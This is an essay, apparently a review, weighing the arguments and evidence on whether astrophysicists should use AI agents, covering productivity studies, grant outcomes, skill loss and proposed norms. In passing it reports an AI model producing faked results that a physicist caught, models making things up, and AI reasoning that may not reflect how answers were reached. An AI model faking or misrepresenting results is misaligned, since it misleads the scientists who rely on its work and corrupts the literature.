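The lead professor's reason for accepting the risks of AI applied to everyone in the room: anyone who refused it would fall behind the people who used it. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* gives this reasoning in pieces, some from the professor and some from Kipping, who compared AI companies to the serpent in Eden. A lab that refuses the apple loses to the lab that bites. Put together, the argument runs:

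1. AI gives a scientist a large advantage.
2. Rival scientists will use it.
3. Posts and grants go to the most productive.
4. So a scientist who abstains will lose out, whatever the ethical objections.

The professor reportedly accepted the objections about jobs, energy use, the climate and the power of billionaires, but set them all aside. Kipping described the mood in the room as "ethics be damned".

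Perhaps he meant that abstaining would achieve nothing. If one astrophysicist cancels his subscriptions, no data centre closes, and a rival gets his grant. That argument is fair for one person but weaker for thirty influential people meeting together, because they could agree on rules that none of them would follow alone.

Or he may have meant that the benefits outweigh the harms. If AI helps him discover things that nobody would otherwise have found, other people share the benefit, which can help offset the damage to the climate. But if AI only helps him win a grant that someone else would have won, his gain is that person's loss, and there is no net benefit to offset the harm.

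### Two labs

In a hypothetical example, two labs compete for the same grants. If neither uses AI, they share the money equally and each gets a benefit of 5. Using AI reduces a lab's benefit by 2, because of subscriptions and the time spent learning and checking. If only one lab uses it, that lab also takes grants worth 3 from the other, so it ends up with 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 and its rival with 5 − 3 = 2. If both use AI, neither takes grants from the other, but each still loses 2 and ends up with 3.

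| | Lab B abstains | Lab B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A abstains | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| Lab A adopts | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Lab A does better by adopting, no matter what Lab B does. If B abstains, A gets 6 instead of 5, and if B adopts, A gets 3 instead of 2. The same is true for B, so both adopt, and both end up with 3 when they could have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, the professor wouldn't need his second premise, because adopting is the better choice whether or not his rivals do it.

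Now suppose AI also helps the labs make discoveries, worth an extra 3 to each lab when both adopt. Each then gets 6, more than the 5 it had without AI. Adopting is still each lab's best choice, but it now leaves both better off, so the dilemma disappears. Any gain above 2, the cost of using AI, would have the same effect.

The argument from competition may therefore correctly predict what scientists will do, but it doesn't show that science will be better for it. That depends on whether adopting agents adds knowledge or only redistributes posts and grants. Even the more optimistic case counts only the effects on the two labs, and leaves out anyone who loses a job or lives with the emissions.

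### Do scientists who use AI publish more?

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from preprints, papers that scientists post online, usually before peer review. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, and used the differences in wording to detect later abstracts that an LLM had probably helped to write. They counted authors as LLM adopters from their first such abstract onwards, and compared changes in adopters' output with changes in the output of similar non-adopters.

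Adoption was associated with a 36.2% rise in output on arXiv, where astronomers post their papers. The rise was 52.9% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 59.8% on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. These increases are large but far less than tenfold. They also date from a time when scientists mostly had chatbots rather than agents.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that they have not shown LLMs caused the rise, because scientists choose whether and when to adopt them. An astronomer who wins a big grant and hires two postdocs will probably publish more, and may start using AI in the same year because she has more to write.

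Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a more specific problem. If a detector flags one paper in five at random, an author has a 20% chance of being flagged in a month with one paper and a 59% chance in a month with four. The first flag is therefore likely to come in a busy month. The month before it had no flagged papers, by definition, so it was probably quiet. If the author's output varies randomly around a steady average, that earlier month will have 80% of the usual number of papers, and the return to normal will look like a 25% rise.

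They then tested this on real arXiv papers. When they replicated the original analysis, they found an average rise in output of about 43%. When they flagged papers at random instead, output still seemed to rise by about 35%. Flagging abstracts that contained an ordinary word such as "data" or "find" gave about 45%. Even when they applied the LLM detector to papers from before ChatGPT existed, they got a rise of about 12%. LLMs may still make scientists more productive, as Renault and colleagues accept, but this method can't measure by how much.

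Other studies have similar weaknesses. One, cited in the research review *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), linked AI adoption with 15% higher productivity in 2023 and 36% in 2024. It also inferred AI use from the text. The review concludes that AI use is associated with higher output, but that nobody has yet established how much of the association is causal.

Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to search 41.3 million natural science papers, published between 1980 and 2025, for those that applied AI. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), they report that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, and received 4.84 times more citations.

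But most of this AI was quite different from what the lead professor was using. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that recognise patterns in images. An astronomer who trained a network to find galaxies in 2018 would count as an AI user, but one who had Claude write all her code in 2025 probably wouldn't unless she mentioned it in her paper's title or abstract.

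Prolific scientists also have more chances to write at least one paper that uses AI, which could explain part of the gap. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause.

### Do grants and posts go to the adopters?

Astronomers do feel pressure to compete. Sokol reports that they treat fast publication and many citations as signs of quality, and that this decides who gets resources. Córdova Rosado, the postdoc who thought the tools were about to take over, compared AI to a wave that will drown anyone who doesn't surf it. Martínez-Galarza admitted that pressure to be more productive might push him towards an LLM. None of this shows that people who abstain from using AI lose out.

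Qian, Wen and colleagues tested that more directly in *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026). They obtained confidential grant proposals, including unsuccessful ones, from two large US universities and estimated how much of each abstract an LLM had written or altered. They compared proposals by the same scientist so that lasting differences in talent between applicants would not distort the result.

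At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, moving from low to high LLM use was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of funding. There was no significant link at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of US astronomy. NIH grants with higher LLM use also led to about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but no significant increase in highly cited papers.

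These are correlations too. A scientist may put more work into a proposal she thinks has a good chance, and part of that work may be polishing it with ChatGPT. The study also measured only AI use in writing, so it can't show whether an agent that runs simulations helps someone get a grant.

It does cast some doubt on the second premise, at least for 2023 to 2025. Proposals fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of LLM use and one in which an LLM had probably written or altered about 10 to 15% of the sentences. Many applicants were still not using LLMs, or were editing the output so heavily that the detector missed it.

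The evidence on jobs is weaker. Hao and colleagues estimated that junior scientists who used AI took 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't. But a growing field with plenty of data may offer both more uses for AI and more jobs. If so, adopting AI in a shrinking field wouldn't bring the same benefit.

### More papers or more knowledge?

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, provides some of the best evidence that AI can add knowledge. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Scientists had moved towards less-studied proteins, though some of the increase may have been attention diverted from other proteins. There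 was not yet a similar shift in early-stage drug development.

AlphaFold answers one well-defined question and is very different from an agent that reads email and writes code. The results also may not carry over to astrophysics. *AI in Science*, a theoretical working paper, predicts that the returns from AI will differ between biology, which has plenty of data, and physics, where anomalies are scarce. Goodman's map of a galaxy's spiral arms is more relevant, but it is a single example.

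Other evidence suggests that AI draws scientists towards the same subjects. Hao and colleagues mapped papers in a mathematical space where those on similar topics lie close together, and measured how far a sample spread from its centre. The spread was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted paper cited one another 22% less than those that cited the same paper done without AI, which suggests that people were working around a popular result but building less on each other's work.

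Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern in grants. Awards with high LLM use were closer to what the agency had recently funded, by about 5 percentile points at the NSF and 4 at the NIH. Wording alone probably doesn't explain this, because having an LLM rewrite older abstracts barely changed how close they were to recently funded work.

However, physics as a whole has not visibly narrowed. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from five disciplines, published between 2015 and 2025. The average difference in vocabulary between two randomly chosen physics papers hardly changed after 2022, even though the number of physics papers began to grow faster.

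Both findings can be true, since AI papers made up only 0.75% of the sample that Hao and colleagues used. The average could also easily barely change if a few hundred exoplanet researchers all turned to the same question, because two random physics papers have little in common to begin with.

Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, built a mathematical model of what scientists do with the time LLMs save them. In the model, LLMs cost almost nothing and cause no extra mistakes, and a scientist keeps improving a paper until her time would be worth more elsewhere.

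For example, an astronomer with a publishable result could spend another week on checks that add 2 units of scientific value. If a week on new projects brings 1 unit, she does the checks. If AI speeds up new projects so that a week brings 3 units, she publishes without the checks. The model predicts that scientists will do "more, less well", unless AI speeds up the checks themselves, which makes the papers more thorough.

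In the model, the scientist produces more value per year than before, because the extra papers more than make up for the lower value of each one. But the model leaves out the time other people spend reading and reviewing those papers. If this takes enough time, science as a whole could still be worse off.

Astronomers compete for some resources that can't grow with their productivity, such as the fixed number of nights a telescope has each year. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth borrows a comparison with adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a tollbooth. Astronomers are in the first version of the two-lab example if AI mainly helps them write better proposals for the same nights, and closer to the second if it helps them find something in archived data that anyone can use. The lead professor was probably in both situations at once.

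### Who can afford the advantage?

The two-lab example assumes that both labs can choose to use agents. If subscriptions like the lead professor's cost $300 a month, a year costs $3,600 for one person and $36,000 for a group of ten. He could afford that, but many graduate students and young postdocs could not. A lab that can't pay stays at 2 while its rival gets 6, even if its members understand the argument.

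*The Forbidden Fruit* also describes a hopeful future in which amateurs do science with a $20 subscription. That is hard to reconcile with the worry about cost. If $20 a month buys most of the advantage, money is a minor barrier for most professional scientists. If the advantage requires hundreds of dollars, most amateurs won't have it.

Astronomers at the Center for Astrophysics argued about this in front of Sokol. Some thought AI might open science to people who don't speak English well, while others worried that science would come to depend on subscriptions to some of the world's richest companies. Kusumegi and colleagues found some support for the hopeful view. On arXiv, output rose by 43.0% among adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 23.7% among those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. But the false rise that Renault and colleagues identified gets larger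 when the detector flags more of an author's papers, so if it flags non-native speakers more often, part of the difference between these two groups isn't real either.

Two more worries, both speculative, came up over lunch during Kipping's visit. The first was that AI companies, which have to repay enormous investments, are keeping prices low until scientists depend on them. In two or three years, once people have lost their old skills and employers expect AI-level output, the companies could charge thousands of dollars a month.

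The two-lab example shows why this could work. When both labs adopt AI and it adds knowledge, each gets 6, but a lab that gives up AI alone falls to 2. A price rise that costs each lab 3 would leave both with 3, less than the 5 they had before AI, and still neither would want to quit alone. Competition between AI companies might prevent this, since the professor already used several models and could switch if only one became expensive.

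The second worry was that AI companies might claim 10, 20 or even 50% of any patent from research done with their tools. Such terms would matter much more to a chemist developing a drug than to an astrophysicist simulating galaxies, who rarely has anything to patent.

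## The case for restraint

In *Agentic research is oxymoronic*, Natalie Hogg (2026) admits that fear of falling behind influenced her. She is a postdoctoral cosmologist at Cambridge who once wanted astronomy to ban LLMs and punish people who used them. Then she joined a research group whose members gave agents access to their computers, and she began using one almost every day. Eight months later, she still thinks agents should do only "grunt work" such as debugging, which she says they usually finish faster than she can.

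She and Roberto Trotta have made two of the fullest arguments for restraint from inside astrophysics, and neither was answering Kipping. Her essay, dated 31 August 2026, doesn't mention him or the meeting. Trotta's preprint came out after Kipping's episode, but the essay itself had appeared nearly eight weeks before Kipping went to Princeton. Trotta (2025) announced on his website, in *On the indiscriminate adoption of AI*, that *Nature Astronomy* had published it on 4 December 2025.

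### Knowledge for humans

Trotta expects AI to be indispensable for handling the data from new telescopes. He objects to letting agents take over the reasoning as well, from choosing a question to writing the paper. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Academia exists to advance knowledge for humans.
2. Scientists who hand their reasoning to agents become worse at it, and students never learn it.
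3. People who can't reason like scientists can't understand or supervise what agents produce.
4. So indiscriminate adoption defeats the purpose of academia, even if it produces more results.

If he is right, the lead professor's speed is irrelevant. A department could publish ten times as many papers and still fail, because fewer people would understand them.

Trotta also doubted that agents could do truly new science, and cited a 2025 test in which the best agent scored below 20% at replicating published astrophysics papers. Models have improved so much since then that this is the most dated part of his essay. But his main argument doesn't depend on agents being weak, because better ones would give scientists more reason to hand over their thinking.

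Cecilia Garraffo, who heads the AI group at the Center for Astrophysics, doesn't share his idea of what science is for. Sokol described her reaction to a 1934 glass photograph on which Muriel Mussells Seyfert had marked hundreds of galaxies by hand, and asked what would happen if people no longer made such discoveries themselves. Garraffo replied that she loved to "chase the truth" and that the marking had clearly been tedious. She said that astronomers should use AI if it could reach deep truths faster, and that hiding those truths so that people could feel they had found them would be rather narcissistic.

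She could still accept Trotta's first premise as he words it, because knowledge can be for humans even if humans didn't find it. Nearly every physicist who understands general relativity learned it from someone else, and physicists could learn a machine's theory from a textbook too. Trotta's premise supports restraint only if people also stop understanding science when they stop doing it.

The claim about lost ability is therefore both the most important premise and the weakest. Trotta supports it with experiments on creative thinking and a study of people who wrote essays with an LLM's help. He says only that it "seems plausible" that the results carry over to scientific reasoning and coding.

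His conclusion is also vague. Few people would defend *indiscriminate* adoption, and he doesn't specify which uses he would allow. He ends by asking for a debate between scientists and humanists.

### Can an agent interpret a result?

Natalie Hogg proposes letting agents compute but requiring people to interpret the results. She imagines an astronomer who measures the Hubble parameter, which describes how fast the universe is expanding, and posts a single page with her name, the number and its error bars. Other astronomers wouldn't accept this as a reasonable contribution. They would want to know how the number relates to earlier measurements and what it means. If it disagreed with another team's value, for example, someone would have to judge whether an instrument was at fault or the standard theory was incomplete.

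She argues that scientists can delegate a computation because they can check whether the answer is correct. An interpretation has no correct answer to compare it with, and anyone who questions it is already interpreting. She concludes that scientists who can interpret a result should do so themselves, and that those who can't interpret it can't honestly take responsibility for the paper.

She adds that an agent's output by definition isn't research, because the OECD's *Frascati Manual* treats human input as inherent to creativity. This adds little, since the manual is a 2015 guide to collecting statistics on research and development. It may help a government decide what to count, but it can't settle whether an agent's paper is worth reading.

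The weakest premise is that someone who *can* interpret a result should always do so herself. Professors often let a student propose an explanation and then criticize it. By Hogg's account, such criticism is interpretation, so a scientist who criticizes an agent's explanation restores human judgement to the paper.

She might answer that people won't really do it. In Ergosphere's *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), the Berkeley cosmologist Minas Karamanis recalls an earlier essay in which she feared that she wouldn't check an LLM's output carefully enough. Her fear is sensible, given how quickly Anthropic's testers stopped noticing dangerous commands, but it is about tired people with deadlines and doesn't show that delegating interpretation is wrong in principle.

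Her line between computing and interpreting is also hard to draw. Someone who writes a galaxy simulation has to decide which gas physics to include and which to approximate, and those choices affect what the result means. Trotta similarly says that scientific coding often requires understanding the physical and statistical models behind it. He would probably be warier than she is of letting an agent write a new simulation.

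One reply to both of them is that scientists already depend on software they have never read. Few people who run a large cosmological code have read its hundreds of thousands of lines, and Kipping couldn't inspect how Mathematica attempted his integral. Hiranya Peiris, also at Cambridge, thinks such dependence can be healthy. According to FQxI's *Large Language Models Are Not the Problem*, she distinguishes *augmenting* astrophysics with better tools, as telescopes and computers do, from *automating* it, which takes people out of the process of understanding.

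The reply works well for established software. Somebody wrote Gadget and can explain it, and hundreds of other users have had a chance to run into its bugs. When an agent writes a new analysis program overnight for one paper, there may be nobody who can explain it and no other users. Mol (2026), in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, lists "black box" software and data analysis among the main perceived threats to academic science. A scientist could remove much of the difference by reading and publishing the agent's program, though that would use up some of the time she had saved.

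### A literature nobody trusts

Natalie Hogg also predicts that as papers accumulate that no human has interpreted, readers will trust the literature less, and then their colleagues less. She calls this "deliteration". The prediction doesn't depend on her definition of research.

There are early signs of the strain she describes. Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the American Astronomical Society's journals, told Sokol that submissions had surged since LLMs became popular and that reviewers were harder to find. Some of the correspondence is so odd that he suspects he is writing to agents. He fears that journals will have to resort to "pretty much arbitrary gatekeeping", which would hurt unknown authors most, including good ones. Héloïse Stevance, writing for the University of Oxford (2026) two days before Kipping's episode, criticised the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for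 their relaxed response to more than 100 made-up citations in accepted papers.

None of this shows that astronomers have stopped trusting one another. Distrust could also be milder, with readers ignoring most new papers and relying on groups they know. Many must do that already, since nobody can read everything.

Hogg, like David Hogg of New York University, rejects punishment and a formal ban. She wants journals to make authors declare that they did all the interpretation themselves, and she wants authors to publish their data so that others can see how they reached that interpretation. She also wants students and postdocs to have contracts of at least four or five years, to ease the pressure to publish quickly.

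The declaration would cost little to introduce, but authors could easily sign it falsely, and those who lied would keep their advantage over those who didn't. Sokol mentions a 20-year-old in Chennai who wrote that an American Astronomical Society journal had accepted a study produced by his automated system. By his account, the journal later rejected it because he hadn't disclosed how he used AI. If so, the journal enforced its disclosure rule, but only after the paper had passed review. Longer contracts would cost far more, but they would reduce the temptation to cheat.

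### Skill atrophy

*The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* compares what AI may do to scientists with what satellite navigation did to drivers. People used to find their way from memory, but now they follow their phones, and many would be lost without them. Kipping worries that scientists will lose their skills in coding, mathematics and independent problem-solving in the same way.

The comparison covers both losing a skill and never acquiring it. A taxi driver who has known the city for twenty years may forget it, and someone who learned to drive using phone navigation may never get to know it. Most experiments with AI have tested something closer to the second problem.

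*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In one, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions, so anyone using it could get the answer by asking. They then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants who had had GPT-5 solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone from the start, and also skipped more of them.

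Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this gap was probably too large. They had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI who were bad at fractions could pass that filter by copying from GPT-5. In all, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. When they repeated the experiment and used a test beforehand to filter people, the scores were 71% and 77%, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

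Results also varied with how people used the AI. Those who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. However, participants chose how to use it. The few who reported ignoring the AI solved 89%, far more than the people who never had it. The AI is unlikely to have improved their skill with fractions, since they didn't use it. The keenest people probably chose to work alone.

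The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget fractions. The people with AI had missed some practice and had perhaps grown used to instant answers. Their pay also didn't depend on their scores, so they had little reason to try hard once they lost access to it.

An experiment with programmers is closer to the lead professor's work. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. On a quiz about the library afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial. The AI group took about 23 minutes on the tasks and the other group about 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging, a skill a person needs to supervise an agent.

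People who used AI to understand the code did better here too. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked AI conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The study had only 52 people and did not randomly assign them to these styles of use, so the split is suggestive at best. But it fits the fraction results, and a scientist who wants to keep learning can easily try asking AI conceptual questions.

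People may also fail to notice what they haven't learned. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with AI overstated how well they would do alone. An astrophysicist who judges her skills by the papers she finishes with an agent could also overestimate what she can do without it.

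### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The lead professor learned to code long before he had an agent, so he faces the same risk as the experienced taxi driver. The best evidence on this risk comes from doctors who use software that marks possible bowel growths on the screen during colonoscopies.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres. The study compared colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by about a fifth. But the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed.

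*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The study counted polyps of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian and Polish rates aren't directly comparable.

| Share of colonoscopies with a find | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
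|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss or gain in skill. This is the strongest evidence against Kipping's worry, but it is far from conclusive. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23%, nearly as bad as in Poland. Since the software didn't help them find more polyps, they may never have come to rely on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

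One smaller study suggests the opposite. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the past records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better.

In all these studies, the doctor still held the instrument and looked at the screen. A scientist who has an agent write all her code gets almost no practice at coding, so the colonoscopy results could understate her risk of losing skill. They could also overstate it, because she may read the code and think about the physics every day.

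There is fairly good evidence that people learn less when AI gives them answers, but only weak, conflicting evidence that experts lose what they already know. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the short experiments don't show lasting skill loss, and cites a 2024 study that found neither harm nor learning after the help ended. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the research doesn't yet support a claim either way about the whole population.

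### Are the old skills worth keeping?

Even if scientists lose skills, they may gain more useful ones. *The Forbidden Fruit* lists some that help in working with agents, such as splitting a problem into pieces a model can handle and staying patient when the model makes things up. Astronomy has exchanged old skills for new ones before. Sokol recounts that one early project hired hairdressers, whom the French Revolution had put out of work, to calculate logarithms by hand. Few astronomers would want to recover that skill now that computers have made it useless.

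But agents make mistakes that their users must be able to debug, whereas a pocket calculator almost never gets a logarithm wrong. Karamanis's essay gives the example of Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who got a publishable paper out of Claude only because he recognised its faked results, which he could do after decades of similar calculations by hand. An astrophysicist may publish a wrong galaxy mass and never find out, while a driver whose phone misdirects her at least finds out when she arrives at the wrong place.

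The case for letting old skills go therefore gets stronger as agents become more reliable. Karamanis expects that agents will still need human supervisors, because stronger models will take on harder problems. He may be right about the hardest problems, but that doesn't mean every astronomer must be able to write every routine program. He says his experienced colleagues would be slower but not lost if every AI company went bankrupt tomorrow.

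### Discoveries that nobody understands

Kipping also worries about what would happen if AI succeeded. In *The Forbidden Fruit*, he imagines a superintelligence that designs a working fusion reactor no human can understand. People would have the electricity, but he isn't sure he would want to live in a world where everything seemed like magic.

Many people would accept electricity from a reactor that no one understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than half a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it helped patients. The reactor's owners could also easily measure how much power it produced, which is an important test. Understanding the reactor would still have practical value, because it would help them predict when it might fail and repair it without the AI's help.

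AlphaFold already offers a mild version of this trade. *The Death Of The Scientist* (Walker, 2025), an essay published seven weeks before the Princeton meeting, points out that AlphaFold can predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins without explaining the physics that makes them fold. It works well for the twenty or so amino acids found in life on Earth, but it would need more data to handle proteins built from the hundreds found in meteorites, whereas a theory of folding might cover both.

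Still, Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold also drew biologists towards less-studied proteins. Human understanding can start from an opaque result if somebody has the time and money to keep looking for an explanation.

Trotta warns that the reasons an LLM gives for an answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. This matters little when people can check the answer itself, as with Kipping's integral or a mathematical proof they can follow line by line. The reactor is a harder case because people can't understand the result itself, however honestly the AI describes its reasoning.

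His worry is more convincing in his own field than in the example he chose. Karamanis contrasts astrophysics with medicine, where a cure for Alzheimer's would be invaluable whoever or whatever discovered it. Nobody's life depends on whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old. If an AI produced a correct theory of dark matter that no person could follow, astronomers could use it to make predictions, but they would still lack much of what they want from a theory.

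Delay would also do less harm in astronomy. Holding back a reactor that people don't understand could mean more years of burning coal and gas, while most galaxies will look the same in a decade. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, Garraffo's deputy, told Sokol he would find it more rewarding to spend months solving a problem with another person than minutes with the most brilliant chatbot. He saw no point in rushing to understand the universe if it meant "a step back in the human experience".

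## Positions between adoption and refusal

David Hogg, Hiranya Peiris, A. R. Rao and David Kipping all use LLMs in their work, but none shares the lead professor's reported view that the advantage of using them makes the objections irrelevant. They disagree about what is at stake and how much work a scientist should hand over.

### What is astrophysics for?

In *Why do we do astrophysics?* (2026), David Hogg argues that astronomers can't decide what to do about AI until they know why they do their work. He posted the white paper on 10 February, nine days after Kipping's episode. He assumes that LLMs will eventually match people at data science, although he called their current output "slop".

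He starts with a list of "points of agreement", some of which he expects colleagues to reject. One is that astrophysics has to produce something new, so nobody becomes an astrophysicist by reading about the subject or repeating a famous measurement. Another, which he takes from Kant, is that people are always ends and never merely means, so a professor should give a student a task because the student will benefit, not just because somebody has to do it.

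He also holds that astrophysics is, roughly, its literature. An unpublished measurement never becomes part of the field, and authors have a duty to cite relevant work. But they can't cite papers they don't trust, so a large number of doubtful papers would give them an enormous amount to check.

Finally, Hogg says astrophysics has no "clinical value", meaning that nobody uses its results in a way that would expose a mistake. If biologists are wrong about how two proteins interact, a drug that relies on their work will fail. A wrong estimate of the dark matter near the Sun can stay in the literature and mislead later researchers. Hogg makes an exception for the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. For the rest of astrophysics, he concludes that the next result matters less than the people working on it, and that they have to be especially rigorous because practical use won't expose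 their mistakes.

His most contentious point is that astrophysicists don't do astrophysics to find out the answers. He reasons that anyone who can earn a doctorate in it could make more money elsewhere and pay several astrophysicists to find the answers sooner. At most, this shows that they don't want *only* the answers. Someone can want to know what dark matter is and also want to help find out. Cecilia Garraffo, who would gladly let AI reach deep truths faster, seems to care about the answers a great deal.

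### Let them cook, or ban and punish?

Hogg tests two extreme policies against his list. Under "let-them-cook", LLMs would plan, carry out, write up and submit most research, and people would read and discuss it. He takes this policy seriously because it would produce new knowledge efficiently without using anyone as a means to an end, and the public could still enjoy the discoveries.

His main objection is about speed. An LLM that finishes in minutes what takes a team months works about 100,000 times faster, and he guesses that American astronomers already control enough computers to run about 10,000 copies. Together the copies could write a billion times as many papers as one person. Even 100 million papers a year, divided among 10,000 astronomers, would be 27 a day each, and every astronomer would have to cite the relevant ones.

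People could not keep up with the machines, so they would end up reading a literature written by them. Since nobody learns astrophysics by reading about it, there would eventually be no astrophysicists. Hogg expects the subject to disappear from universities, and thinks astrophysics would no longer be for humans once they stopped doing it.

He invites readers to find the flaw in this argument and suggests one himself, that there may not be a billion good ideas a year. He answers that machines would still do most of whatever work there was. But journals could also refuse routine papers, or astronomers could relax the duty to cite everything relevant.

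Speed alone wouldn't drive people out of astrophysics. People still run marathons although cars are faster. But astrophysics differs from running because, for Hogg, repeating what has already been done doesn't count as doing it. His conclusion therefore requires machines to reach nearly every new result first. That is a strong assumption, since he also says that every astrophysicist has more ideas than time.

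"Ban-and-punish" would forbid LLMs for all but menial tasks and penalise anyone who used them for more. Astrophysics would carry on much as it did in 2019, so the policy satisfies almost all of his points. He still rejects it, partly because LLMs' work would become harder to recognise as they improved, and astronomers would have to put more and more effort into policing one another. A ban would also waste public money whenever AI could make the same measurement faster.

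His more important objection may be that a ban would violate academic freedom, which he extends to students and postdocs as well as professors. Academic freedom doesn't cover inventing data, but an astronomer who uses an LLM to speed up a correct program isn't deceiving anyone, as long as she discloses it.

Hogg is not sure he can find a middle way, but he likes two rules of thumb that colleagues suggested. One is to treat an LLM like a colleague who isn't a co-author. An astronomer might ask such a colleague to help speed up her code, but not to write the code or the introduction to her paper. The other is not to ask people to read something that took far less time to write than to read. He commits only to disclosure, and he thinks scientists might have to publish every exchange they have with an LLM during a project.

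The colleague rule is stricter than it sounds. The lead professor routinely broke it by not looking at every edit Claude made to his code. Kipping also broke it when he had Claude Code do his two-day programming job.

### Changing what science rewards

Peiris thinks astronomers are worrying about the wrong thing. In her April *Nature Astronomy* comment, she argues that their profession rewarded volume over quality for decades before ChatGPT, and got thin, badly checked papers as a result. If an LLM can reproduce someone's contribution, such as running an existing program on a new data set, she thinks that contribution contained little science.

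Peiris wants hiring and promotion to depend on quality rather than productivity, which would remove much of the pressure to adopt AI agents for speed. This is also a reply to the argument from competition, which rests on the assumption that posts and grants go to the most productive scientists.

She uses Claude to test her arguments before she takes them to colleagues, and members of her team use AI to write code. Neither use worries her, though she shares the concern about systems that design, run, write up and submit a project with little human oversight. She thinks people wrongly extend that concern to discussing ideas with AI or coding with it.

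Hogg had objected that LLMs give different answers to the same prompt, which makes research that uses them hard to reproduce. Claude might write a different program each time a team asks it for one that measures the brightness of galaxies. But if the team tests and publishes one version, anyone who runs it on the same data will get the same numbers. Peiris concludes that Hogg's objection applies only when the LLM's output is the final product. She is right about the code, though a published program doesn't record which alternatives the LLM suggested or why the team chose this one.

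They also differ on disclosure. Hogg is prepared to publish every exchange, whereas Peiris points out that nobody asks scientists to publish their hallway conversations. She would have scientists disclose LLMs as they disclose other software, and expect them to be able to explain and defend every analysis in their papers. Her rule would be much less work, but referees would find it hard to enforce because they rarely question authors in person.

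The weakest part of her case is her claim that LLMs add a risk "of degree, not of kind", because a journal that can barely handle the current number of thin papers may be unable to handle three times as many. She also doesn't explain how the profession would change its incentives. If one department stopped counting papers, its postdocs would still be applying for jobs at departments that count them.

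Rao, of the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai, expects AI to break those incentives by itself. In *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026), he assumes that most astrophysicists now write papers instead of doing astrophysics, and that AI can write papers but can't do astrophysics. He admits that both assumptions are extreme.

If papers were marked out of ten and AI could write papers up to a five, an astronomer who published a stream of fours would no longer impress anyone, because anybody could generate them. To stand out, she would have to write a six, which takes an original idea about the physics. Counting papers would become pointless, and Rao hopes researchers will spend the time they save on the questions that drew them to the subject. He also expects postdoctoral jobs to disappear, a loss he treats rather lightly.

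Rao allows that AI will get better but assumes that only people will ever reach the highest marks, and he offers no rigorous argument for this. ChatGPT's success with Alyssa Goodman's galaxy makes the assumption harder to accept. If there is no such limit, writing better papers won't keep astronomers ahead of AI permanently, because AI will eventually write those too.

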